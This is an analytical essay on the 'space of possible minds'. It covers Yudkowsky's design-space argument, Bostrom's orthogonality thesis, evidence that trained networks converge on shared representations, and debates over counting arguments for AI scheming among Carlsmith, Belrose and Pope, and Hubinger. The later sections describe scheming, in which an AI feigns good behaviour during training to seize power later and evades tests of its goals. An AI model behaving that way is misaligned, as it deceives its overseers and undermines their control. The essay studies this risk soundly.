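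Phil Goetz, commenting on the post at Overcoming Bias, agreed that the space of minds is very large but rejected the example. He argued that every English document contains the word "the", but that this does not make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than an English novel is like a Russian one. Goetz is right that a shared component is little evidence of how similar two things are overall. Another reader defended the example as an illustration of lock-in, since evolution cannot easily replace a part that other parts rely on, whereas AI designers need not all start from the same part.

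Yudkowsky then describes a map on which all human beings fit into a tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which are smarter than ours but still recognisably people, and around that is a larger region of "posthuman" minds that transhumans might grow into. These regions lie inside a sphere of all possible minds, including AIs too strange for either region. The sphere lies within a space of optimization processes, which also contains natural selection. Like Wright's contour map, this one has no labelled axes. Yudkowsky also gives no rule for deciding what counts as a mind, as one reader complained.

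He says human beings must fit into a dot because a sexually reproducing species cannot vary too much. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, explains why, drawing on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Suppose an eye needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene is present in 20 per cent of the population. If the genes combine at random, only one individual in 3,125 has a complete eye. An organ that needed a hundred genes, each present in 99 per cent of the population, would be complete in only 37 per cent of individuals. Complex organs, including the main parts of the brain, must therefore be nearly universal in a species. This is a good argument that people share a basic design, though it does not show that the remaining differences are unimportant.

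Yudkowsky's only calculation in the post concerns minds that can be described in a trillion bits or less. A trillion bits, about the information in 170 human genomes, allows 2^(10¹²), or about 10^(3 × 10¹¹), different descriptions. The Library of Mendel has only about 10^(1.8 × 10⁹) sequences. Yudkowsky reasons that any claim about all minds has 2^(10¹²) chances to be false, while any claim that at least one mind has some property has as many chances to be true. He therefore warns against saying that all minds do something, or that none do. He thinks people who make such claims have usually imagined what they would do in the mind's place. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* restates the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices.

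The warning is sensible, but the huge number supports it less than it seems to. Most strings of a trillion bits probably describe no mind, just as most DNA sequences probably build no animal. The chances are also not independent. For example, one reader suggested that no intelligent being can predict its own actions, and a proof of this would cover every mind, however many there were. The argument also concerns only what exists somewhere in the space. Arbital's version allows that one can still ask what most minds are like, which is a question about probability.

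### Resemblance and borrowing

Yudkowsky's map looks a lot like Dennett's Design Space, but there is no clear evidence that he took it from Dennett. His 2008 post mentions neither Dennett nor Dawkins. The bibliography of his 2002 paper includes Dawkins's *Climbing Mount Improbable* but nothing by Dennett. This suggests that Yudkowsky knew Dawkins's account of gradual evolution, but it doesn't show that the map came from it. Bostrom used a similar picture in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), citing Yudkowsky but not Dennett or Dawkins.

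The idea of a space of minds is also older than Dennett's book. The British philosopher Aaron Sloman published a paper called "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. Dennett's own test for copying is to look for shared mistakes and arbitrary details, and there are no obvious ones here. "Design space" is an ordinary engineering phrase, and anyone who counts combinations will find far more than anyone could build.

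Other writers on AI do cite Dawkins. *The Selfish Machine* cites his 1983 work for the claim that natural selection is the only known natural process that can produce functional complexity. That claim comes from his account of evolution rather than his picture of a space of possible organisms.

### What an engineer can do that evolution cannot

Yudkowsky's argument that engineers should end up building unfamiliar kinds of mind comes from his posts on evolution as a designer. A map of possible minds does not explain why they would. Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor write in their summary, *Stupidity of Evolution*, that evolution can reach only "a very limited area in the design space", and reaches it slowly.

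*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) puts numbers on the slowness. If a mutation raises fitness by a fraction s in a population of N, and it succeeds in spreading, it takes about

2 ln(N)/s

generations to reach every member. For an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. The mutation also has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading each time it appears. In a population of a million, with one copying error per 100 million DNA letters, a particular mutation appears about once in a hundred generations. On average, it would take nearly 1,700 generations for a successful copy to appear and about another 900 for it to spread.

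Mutations that depend on each other are even less likely to spread. Suppose mutation B raises fitness by 5 per cent, but only in animals that already have mutation A. While only 1 per cent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent, and its chance of spreading is about one in a thousand. B therefore usually spreads only after A has become common.

*The Wonder of Evolution* explains how evolution can still build machinery whose parts all need each other. Part A is useful alone, and part B makes it work better. A then changes into a version that works only with B, and later parts come to depend on both. In the end, removing any part breaks the machine, although every earlier stage worked. DNA and the ribosome, which builds proteins from the information in DNA, are now useless without each other. Yudkowsky thinks RNA came before both, because it can store information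 and speed up chemical reactions, though DNA and proteins do these jobs better. Many biologists favour this explanation, but nobody has confirmed it.

The human retina shows what this method cannot easily fix. Its light-sensitive cells are at the back, and the nerve fibres run across the front and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. *An Alien God* points out that no single mutation could both turn the cells around and reroute the nerves. An animal with only one of these changes would be blind. An engineer could make both changes at once, or make one now in preparation for the other. A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and publish it for others to copy.

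Yudkowsky's 2002 paper applies the argument to minds. People think partly in mental images, and he suggests that evolution used the brain's sensory areas for this because they already existed, whereas a designer might have built a separate system. But he warns designers not to discard such features too quickly, since early AI researchers tried to do without anything like senses and failed.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing it would take to evolve intelligence again by brute force. They suppose that about 10²⁵ neurons have been alive at any time during a billion years of evolution. Simulating all of them within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second, depending on how detailed each neuron is. (From their own inputs, the lower figure should be about 10³⁴.) The fastest computer in 2012 performed 10¹⁶. An engineer could avoid much of the work, because evolution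 keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and much of selection is for traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Little is known about how much computing this would save, and Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

Engineers have these advantages only if they understand the parts, and nobody designs the inner workings of a modern language model part by part. Its makers choose an overall structure and a training task. A computer then calculates how a slight change to each of the model's billions of numbers would affect its errors, adjusts them all a little, and repeats. This process differs from evolution because it coordinates billions of changes at once, and a half-trained model that performs badly can still be trained further. Like evolution, though, it searches by small steps without foresight. Engineers also have habits,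 and most new models are variations on earlier ones.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe modern AIs as grown rather than crafted. They use evolution mainly as an analogy for training, whereas the earlier posts contrasted it with engineering. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who use contraception. One of the earlier posts, *Thou Art Godshatter*, compared people with imaginary agents that care only about spreading their genes. These agents would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets reduced their number of descendants, whereas people eat them because they like the taste.

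The prediction that AIs may have strange motives used to rest on the argument that engineers can choose from a much wider range of designs than evolution can. The argument now is that training may produce motives nobody chose. This does not require the space of minds to be large, only that more than one set of motives can do well in training.

### Bostrom's goals and Dennett's makers

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, describes human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains would look almost the same, even under a microscope. He adds in a footnote that differences that look small can have large effects on how a brain works.

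Bostrom argues that an AI could be less like us than an alien would be. An alien would presumably have evolved, so we would expect it to care about things like food, injury and its offspring. An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. This is part of his orthogonality thesis, which states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Unlike Yudkowsky's map, Bostrom's space of agents has two named axes, intelligence and goals.

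The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom says it does not imply that every combination is easy to build. He also claims that it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, than human values. That is plausible if a programmer writes the goal as a formula, but less clear for a language model, whose training data contain a great deal about human values and very little about counting sand.

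Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the same picture. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) says that superintelligent machines might occupy much more alien regions of the space than any human mind does, but it notes that people will program them.

Some things about minds can be predicted even though the space of possible minds is large. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. In Dennett's terms, these shared goals would be Good Tricks for agents. Bostrom also expects some AIs to be predictable because they inherit their motives from people. His example is a detailed computer copy of a human brain, though he warns that the copying or later improvements could corrupt its values.

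Dennett would extend the idea of inheritance to every artifact, since he places engineers and their products on the tree of life. *The Selfish Machine* argues similarly that even if aliens were designed by other aliens, the chain of designers almost certainly leads back to natural selection. Yudkowsky could accept this and still say that engineers are free to build something unlike themselves. We can infer very little from a shared history until we know how much of the maker ends up in the product. Little of a designer's mind ends up in a pocket calculator, but a language model contains patterns from the writing of millions of people.

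### Learning from human text

The main objection to treating AIs as samples from a vast space is that the most prominent ones learn from us. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. To predict well, it has to learn what makes some continuations more likely than others, including facts about the world and the beliefs, feelings and aims of the writers.

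One of Yudkowsky's readers made a related objection on Overcoming Bias. He argued that the post treats minds as if DNA determined them, when much of a human mind comes from other people. If wolves raised a clone of Einstein, he said, the clone would have a clever wolf mind in a human body. On this view, a machine that absorbed human culture could be closer to us than we would expect from its hardware.

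The objection uses a premise of the original argument against it. Evolved minds are supposed to be a poor guide to possible minds because each lineage stays close to its starting point. But a language model's later training has a starting point too. Developers usually continue from a model that has already learned from human text, instead of starting again from random numbers. If a search tends to stay near where it begins, this later training may leave the model fairly close to that text.

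How close a language model is to a human mind depends on what we compare. A model that can continue a love letter, a legal contract or a murderer's confession has learned from many people and need not resemble any one of them. Their writing also leaves out most of what went on in their heads; people rarely write down how they keep their balance or recognise a face, for example.

### Do different systems learn the same things?

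Similarities between AI systems that learned from different data would be better evidence, because they could not all come from copying human sentences. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and colleagues argued that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways. A network represents a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers, and two items are close together if their lists are similar. The researchers used captioned pictures to check whether a vision network and a language network put the same items close together. For example, if the vision network puts a picture of a beach near a picture of a harbour, the language network should put their captions near each other.

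Better language models agreed more closely with vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that both kinds of network are learning about the same world, as prisoners in Plato's cave might work out the shape of an object from different shadows. But the agreement was far from complete, and they mention that researchers may also have contributed to it by favouring designs that seem human-like. People also write the captions and decide what in a picture is worth mentioning.

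In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues went further with text alone. They translated one model's lists of numbers into another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both, which would be very hard if the two models organised meanings in unrelated ways. This is impressive evidence of a shared structure. But all the models had learned from human text, so it does not show what a mind that hadn't would be like.

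Neuroscientists have made similar comparisons with brains. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues showed pictures to monkeys and to networks trained to recognise objects. They could use a network's internal activity to predict much of how neurons in a high-level visual area of the monkeys' brains would respond, although the network had not learned from brain recordings. Others later found that they could use language models to predict some of the brain activity of people listening or reading. In such studies, researchers usually fit a formula to some of the recordings and test it on the rest. A good prediction shows that the network and the brain contain related information, but they could process it differently.

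Different systems may also handle information in similar ways. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models. The term comes from a theory of the human mind in which a small shared store makes its contents available to many separate processes. Such a store could be a Good Trick for any system that must combine different kinds of information. It could also have arisen because the models learned to imitate people whose minds work that way, so we cannot infer from this case alone how common workspaces would be among minds in general.

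### Shared knowledge and different motives

Even if all capable minds represented the world in the same way, they could still want different things. A fox and a rabbit may both know where the gaps in a hedge are, but one uses that knowledge to hunt and the other to escape. A fraudster may understand a victim's hopes very well without sharing them. Evidence that networks and brains represent objects or sentences similarly is therefore weak evidence about their motives.

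This reply is stronger against the comparisons of representations than against the argument from human text. Human writing also shows people pursuing goals and caring for each other, and a model that learns to continue it may pick up some of these tendencies. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that imitating a feeling does not require having it, as an actor can play a drunk without drinking. This is a fair warning against judging a model by its tone, but it does not show that the model's tendencies are inhuman, since what matters in practice is how the model behaves when it has a task.

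In the short essay *The space of minds* (November 2025), AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy describes animal intelligence as a single point or small cloud in a large space. His account includes both human influence and other pressures, and he thinks what each process selects for matters most.

| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What shapes them | Survival and reproduction in a dangerous world | Predicting human text, then earning rewards on set problems and approval from users |
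| Social pressure | Alliances, rivals and family | Tests of which version keeps more people using the product |
| Cost of failing a task | Possibly death | A lower score |
| Expected result | Fear, anger, curiosity and a desire for status | Imitation, guessing what a task rewards, and flattery |

Karpathy also uses this contrast to explain why language models are so uneven in ability. An animal that fails at one essential task may die, so selection favours all-round competence, whereas a model can miscount the letter r in "strawberry" without being eliminated. The miscounting also has a simpler explanation, which is that language models usually receive text in chunks of several letters rather than one letter at a time.

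Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with intelligence that is not animal, though he adds that the encounter is muddled because the models are built from human writing. He argues from how the systems are made and does not measure how much each pressure contributes. His argument still gives a reason to expect particular differences. Nothing in a language model's training resembles hunger, but much of it rewards answers that people like, so a model is more likely to depart from human motives by flattering people than by taking an interest in counting sand. He thinks the later kinds of training are becoming more important. If he is right, a model that starts out familiar because it learned from human text may not stay that way.

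## What the size of a space implies without a probability measure

Karpathy's comparison is about what training tends to produce, whereas Yudkowsky's trillion-bit calculation is about what could exist. A huge number of possible minds bears on these two questions very differently. Take kindness towards people as an example, and compare two claims about it:

- Some possible mind lacks it.
- Most minds lack it, or the next one that engineers build probably will.

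A single example proves the first claim, and a larger space can contain more examples. The second claim is about frequency, so it needs a probability measure as well as a space.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges accepts using a huge space to show that something could exist, but objects to forecasts that treat the next AI as a random draw from that space. For example, Gyges quotes a warning, from writing on the orthogonality thesis, that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated" goal would do nothing that people find worthwhile. Calling the goal "randomly generated" assumes a probability measure, which the size of the space does not provide.

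### Strings of a thousand and a trillion bits

Among all strings of a thousand bits, about one in a million begins with a given pattern of 20 bits, because the first 20 bits can take 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 values. The fraction is the same among strings of a trillion bits. There are far more matching strings, but the number of strings that don't match has grown by the same factor.

Other properties behave differently as the strings get longer:

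| Property | Share of thousand-bit strings | Share of trillion-bit strings |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with a given 20-bit pattern | one in a million | one in a million |
| Contains that pattern somewhere | about one in a thousand | almost all |
| Has only zeros in its first half | one in 2⁵⁰⁰ | one in 2^(500 billion) |

Someone who knows only that a mind takes a trillion bits to describe can't tell how common kindness is among such minds. If kindness required 20 particular bits to be right, it would be equally rare at every length. If many arrangements in many places could produce it, nearly all larger minds would have it. If half of the bits had to be right, it would be vanishingly rare. All three results assume that every string is equally likely.

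### One map and several probabilities

Suppose a creature has a genome of ten bits. If the first bit is 0, the creature grows into a blank form, whatever the other nine bits are. If the first bit is 1, the other nine determine which of 2⁹ = 512 other forms it grows into. There are 1,024 genomes and 513 forms, including the blank one.

The probability of the blank form depends on whether we assume that all genomes or all forms are equally likely, even though the map from genomes to forms is the same. If all 1,024 genomes are equally likely, the probability is 1/2, because 512 of them produce the blank form. A breeder who picked genomes at random would see it that often. If all 513 forms are equally likely, as when drawing at random from a collection with one specimen of each, the probability is 1/513.

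Mutation gives another answer. Suppose a creature with one of the 512 other forms has an offspring with one randomly chosen bit flipped. The offspring is blank only if the first bit flipped, so the probability is 1/10. Blanks will keep appearing even if they all die before breeding.

The measure also affects how surprising a coincidence is, which matters for Dennett's rule about close matches. Two genomes picked at random produce the same form about a quarter of the time, almost always because both forms are blank, whereas two forms picked at random match only once in 513 times.

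### Bertrand's chords and the principle of indifference

The principle of indifference tells us to treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The toy map shows the difficulty, because we could apply the principle to genomes or to forms. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand found the same difficulty in geometry. He imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and asked for the probability that a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of the triangle. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives three ways to choose the chord:

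- Pick two points on the circle at random and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, the chord is longer than a side when the second point lies on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there. The chord is long enough if the point is less than halfway out, so the answer is 1/2.
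- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has its midpoint there. The point must fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over a different quantity. None of them is wrong, because "a random chord" does not specify a method.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize the principle of indifference in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that dice show each face equally often because people make them that way. If we applied the principle to the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners. We could even use it to assign every event a probability of one half, because the event either happens or doesn't.

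They also discuss, but don't accept, a repair by the philosopher Michael Huemer. When one variable explains another, Huemer would apply the principle only to the explanatory variable. In the toy map, genomes explain forms, so the blank form would have a probability of 1/2. This is a sensible reason to prefer genomes, but genomes also have causes, and the probability fell to 1/10 once we took mutation from a living parent into account.

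Giving up the principle altogether would also be awkward. If one of a thousand townspeople has committed a murder and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to suspect each of them about equally, even though the murderer wasn't chosen by lottery. But even here we use some knowledge of the process to decide what to count: we divide our suspicion among people, rather than streets or surnames, because we know that people commit murders.

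### Why simple forms turn up often

If all ten-bit genomes are equally likely, the blank form is common because it fixes only the first bit, while each of the other forms fixes all ten. A form that fixes k bits has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, just as the 20-bit pattern had one of 2⁻²⁰.

Computer programs show the same effect on a larger scale. A monkey with two keys, 0 and 1, has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of typing 01 five hundred times in a row, and the same chance of typing any other particular string of that length. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey can produce the repeating string by typing a short program that prints it. If that program takes 100 bits, the monkey has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of typing it. A string with no pattern needs a program about as long as itself, so it remains extremely unlikely. Martin and colleagues use a similar picture to explain why simple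 biomorphs are common, treating evolution as a random search through algorithms.

The theory measures complexity by description length. The complexity K(x) of an output x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. If P(x) is the probability that a random input to some map gives x, then

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where c depends on the map but not on x. Each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that an output could have.

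The bound holds because a probability can be turned into a description. Anyone with a full description of the map can work out how often each output occurs and give common outputs short code names and rare outputs long ones. An output with a probability of 1/1,024 needs a code name of about ten bits. The map's description and the code name together identify the output, so K(x) cannot be much greater than their combined length. Rearranging this gives the bound, where c is roughly the length of the map's description.

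How much the bound tells us depends on several conditions:

- The inputs must be equally likely, or follow some other distribution that is easy to describe.
- The map must have a short description compared with its outputs. If the map is a huge arbitrary table, c is so large that the bound rules out almost nothing.
- Many inputs must lead to the same output. If every input gave a different output, all outputs would be equally likely.
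- Researchers need a substitute for K(x), because no program can compute it in every case. They often measure how much a data-compression method shrinks the output, and then fit the constants to the data.

The bound also sets only a maximum probability for each output, so a simple output can be rare. It doesn't imply that most draws are simple, because each complex form is unlikely but there are many of them. In the toy map, each of the 512 other forms has a probability of 1/1,024, but together they appear half the time.

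In a footnote to his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, suspects that the result may be almost trivial, because one can give short code names to the likely outcomes of any distribution. The objection is fair when the map needs a long description, but the bound is informative when the map has a short one, because likely outputs must then also have short descriptions in an ordinary programming language. Carlsmith is more impressed by experiments that find the bias using practical measures of complexity.

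*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) applied the theory to living things. Many proteins work in clusters of several copies. A symmetrical ring of four identical proteins needs only one kind of join, which the genome specifies once and the cluster uses four times. An irregular cluster needs separate instructions for different joins, so random mutations should produce symmetrical clusters more often. Johnston and colleagues found the expected bias in protein clusters, in RNA shapes and in a model of how genes control one another.

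Natural selection may have favoured symmetry for reasons similar to those that lead engineers to prefer symmetrical parts, but Johnston and colleagues offer another explanation for at least some of it. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), they describe their claim as one about the "arrival of variation". Selection still acts on the forms that arrive, so a survey of natural protein clusters reflects both the arrival of variation and selection. RNA models are easier to interpret because researchers can fold random sequences that selection has never acted on.

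### An average over all problems

The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, use the opposite assumption, that every possible problem counts equally. Any two search methods then do equally well on average across all problems, provided neither tests the same point twice.

A space of three genotypes, A, B and C, each either fit or unfit, has eight possible landscapes. One searcher tests A and then B, while another tests A and then C. Each finds a fit genotype in six of the eight landscapes, so neither method is better.

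Now suppose that A and B are so similar that they are always both fit or both unfit. Only four landscapes are left. The first searcher succeeds in two of them, because testing B after A adds no information, and the second succeeds in three. The methods were equal before only because, with all eight landscapes counted equally, the result for A gave no information about B.

An average that weights all possible landscapes equally is mostly an average over landscapes with no pattern. Twenty genes with two variants each give about a million genotypes, so a table recording whether each one is fit takes about a million bits. Fewer than one in a thousand such tables can be described in a way that saves more than ten bits. Li and Zhang's comparison with shuffled data showed that real landscapes have much more structure than a typical table of this kind.

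Gyges makes this point about computing, where a method that works on one problem often works on others because the problems people want to solve are similar. Gyges finds the same mistake in creationist calculations that ignore how proteins evolve from one another. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light are about 96 per cent alike.

The theorems are correct, and their measure is explicit, so we can ask whether it suits a particular case. They also remain a useful warning that a search method succeeds only if it fits the structure of the problem.

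### Counting the goals of trained models

In his report, Carlsmith considers whether an AI might behave well during training as part of a plan to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He puts the probability at about 25 per cent for an AI that pursues goals, understands its situation well enough to scheme, and was trained by ordinary methods. He bases this partly on a counting argument.

Suppose that training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that does well without scheming must want gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want to maximise paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, since any of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins until it was powerful enough to stop. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to doing well without it, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.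 The argument assumes that scheming is a good strategy, which Carlsmith examines separately and is unsure about.

He notes that the number of possible goals seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure rather than a count. He also hesitates to infer a probability directly from the number of goals. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it does not follow that Bob ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Similarly, almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories build working cars every day.

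Carlsmith uses an invented example to show how quickly selection could overcome a large count. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of training can halve the set of remaining candidates. A hundred steps would be enough to cancel that numerical advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps would help only if they favoured models that don't scheme. If both kinds of model behave identically in training, selecting by score wouldn't favour either.

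Carlsmith does suggest one way the scores might differ. A schemer has to use some of its computation to work out why it should behave well. If this takes ten steps out of 10,000, it uses 0.1 per cent of the time available. He guesses that this lost time would outweigh any benefit from having a simpler goal, though he calls the numbers a toy calculation.

The version of the argument he finds persuasive is vaguer, and he calls it the "hazy counting argument." He reasons that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is unprincipled.

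### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right without learning the pattern behind them. Far more functions overfit than generalise, because an overfitting function can produce any outputs for new inputs. By the same reasoning as before, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

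One example is a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these are right on all 992 pairs used for training. One picked at random from that group would have roughly a one in 10^185,000,000 chance of being right on at least half of the other pairs, yet real networks do learn to add.

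Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on training examples and badly on others. These bad networks got nearly all of the training examples right, but less than 53 per cent of new ones, where guessing would score 50. Some were close to a normally trained network that scored 98.5 per cent. Ordinary training passed through a region full of bad networks without ending at one, so we can infer very little from their existence about how often training would find them.

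Evan Hubinger, an AI researcher who had made an earlier version of the counting argument, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. A network can compute the same function with many different settings of its parameters (its internal numbers), and simple functions tend to have more of these settings. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory. Memorising the training answers takes 900 bits and leaves 100 free, so 2¹⁰⁰ settings of the memory do this. A rule that takes 100 bits leaves 900 free, so it has 2⁹⁰⁰ settings. If all settings are equally likely, the rule is 2⁸⁰⁰ times as likely as memorisation. Counting settings in this way correctly predicts that networks generalise.

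This reply keeps counting as a method but makes the count depend on simplicity. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay argued that counting and simplicity are the same thing, since a simpler specification leaves more bits free to vary. Another asked what counting still adds once some possibilities are much more probable than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in a thousand tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6.

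It isn't clear which goals a preference for simplicity would favour. Carlsmith supposes that a model already has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them, so a schemer's simpler goal would save at most about 50 of the model's trillion parameters. He regards this as tiny, and it is a tiny share of the model. But its importance depends on how simplicity affects a goal's probability. If each extra bit halves that probability, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

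A different objection, from the LessWrong commenter AviS, is that researchers use the present training method because it doesn't overfit, so its success may be an exception to a rule that holds for most learning methods. Belrose answered that developers will probably train future AIs with some version of the same method, and that anyone who assumes equal probabilities has to explain what would produce them. This is a good answer for overfitting but less reassuring about scheming, because researchers chose their methods for high scores on new examples, and a competent schemer would score highly on those too.

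Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The failure of a counting argument does not support so low a figure, because without a measure we have no more reason to accept a small probability than a large one. They also offer some direct evidence about training. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it detected a chance to escape. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is not yet strong, because language models also learn sharp distinctions when these are useful, such as the difference "not" makes to a sentence.

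### Which functions training favours

Experiments on small networks have measured some of the probabilities that the two sides argue about. In 2020 Chris Mingard and colleagues compared ordinary training with, in effect, drawing a network's parameters at random until it fit a set of examples. Training largely found the same functions that random drawing favoured. Much of the preference for some functions over others therefore seems to come from the structure of the network, before training begins.

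Mingard and colleagues examined this preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions that assign a yes or no to each combination. Most of these functions have no pattern, but networks with random parameters compute simple functions far more often than they would if every function were equally likely.

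Starting with a wider spread of parameters weakened this bias towards simple functions and made a network's internal activity much more sensitive to small changes in its input. Networks with the weaker bias generalised less well when the target function was simple. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so the bias has to be strong enough to offset that growth, as it was in ordinary networks.

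A simple function may not be the one the developer wanted. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, but in every training level the coin was at the far right. The AI learned to go right, and often ignored the coin when they put it somewhere else. Placing the coin randomly in just a couple of per cent of the training levels largely fixed the problem. Countless bizarre strategies would also have fitted the new levels, but the AI learned to go for the coin. The experiment supports Belrose and Pope's claim that training does not pick arbitrarily among everything that fits. It also shows that training can produce the wrong simple goal if the examples don't rule it out.

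### The measure that a developer defines

Every training process defines a probability measure over the models it could produce, even if nobody knows what that measure is. The developer chooses the network's structure, the training examples, the scoring rule and the method of adjusting the parameters. The initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. If the developer repeated the process many times with new random choices, the share of runs that produced a given kind of model would approach the probability of that kind. Testing then changes the measure, because the developer discards models that fail.

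Under this measure, most possible minds have almost no chance of appearing. Gyges points out that an untrained network produces noise or nothing. Human data and earlier models make some kinds of mind far more likely than others, but this does not show how often training produces motives people would want. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster.

For some behaviour, researchers can measure the frequencies directly. Tom McCoy and colleagues trained a hundred copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial parameters of one small part of the model. All of them scored about 84 per cent on ordinary test questions. The researchers then tested whether the copies could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".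 Scores on questions of this kind ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. Training had produced consistent results on the performance its developers were checking, but other behaviour varied largely by chance.

The probability measure exists, but nobody has comparable figures for the property that matters most in this dispute, the goals of the largest models. Training one of these models is too expensive to repeat a hundred times, and developers change their methods from one model to the next. There is also no agreed test for a model's goals, and a scheming model would try to pass any test it recognised.

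In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one commenter argues that this ignorance does not matter much, because almost any measure we could choose would make friendly minds rare unless we built in a lot of specific information to favour them. The post's author replies that this is a counting argument about measures, and suggests that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might give it legs. Yet most animals that intelligent have legs, because evolution did not pick sequences at random. A training process also contains a lot of specific information, but whether it is the right information is an open question.

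The commenter also doubts that anyone can avoid having a probability in mind. You would surely take a bet that pays you a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and loses you one cent if it does, so you must have some idea of the odds. That is true, but taking the bet shows only that you think the chance of survival is greater than about one in 100 billion.
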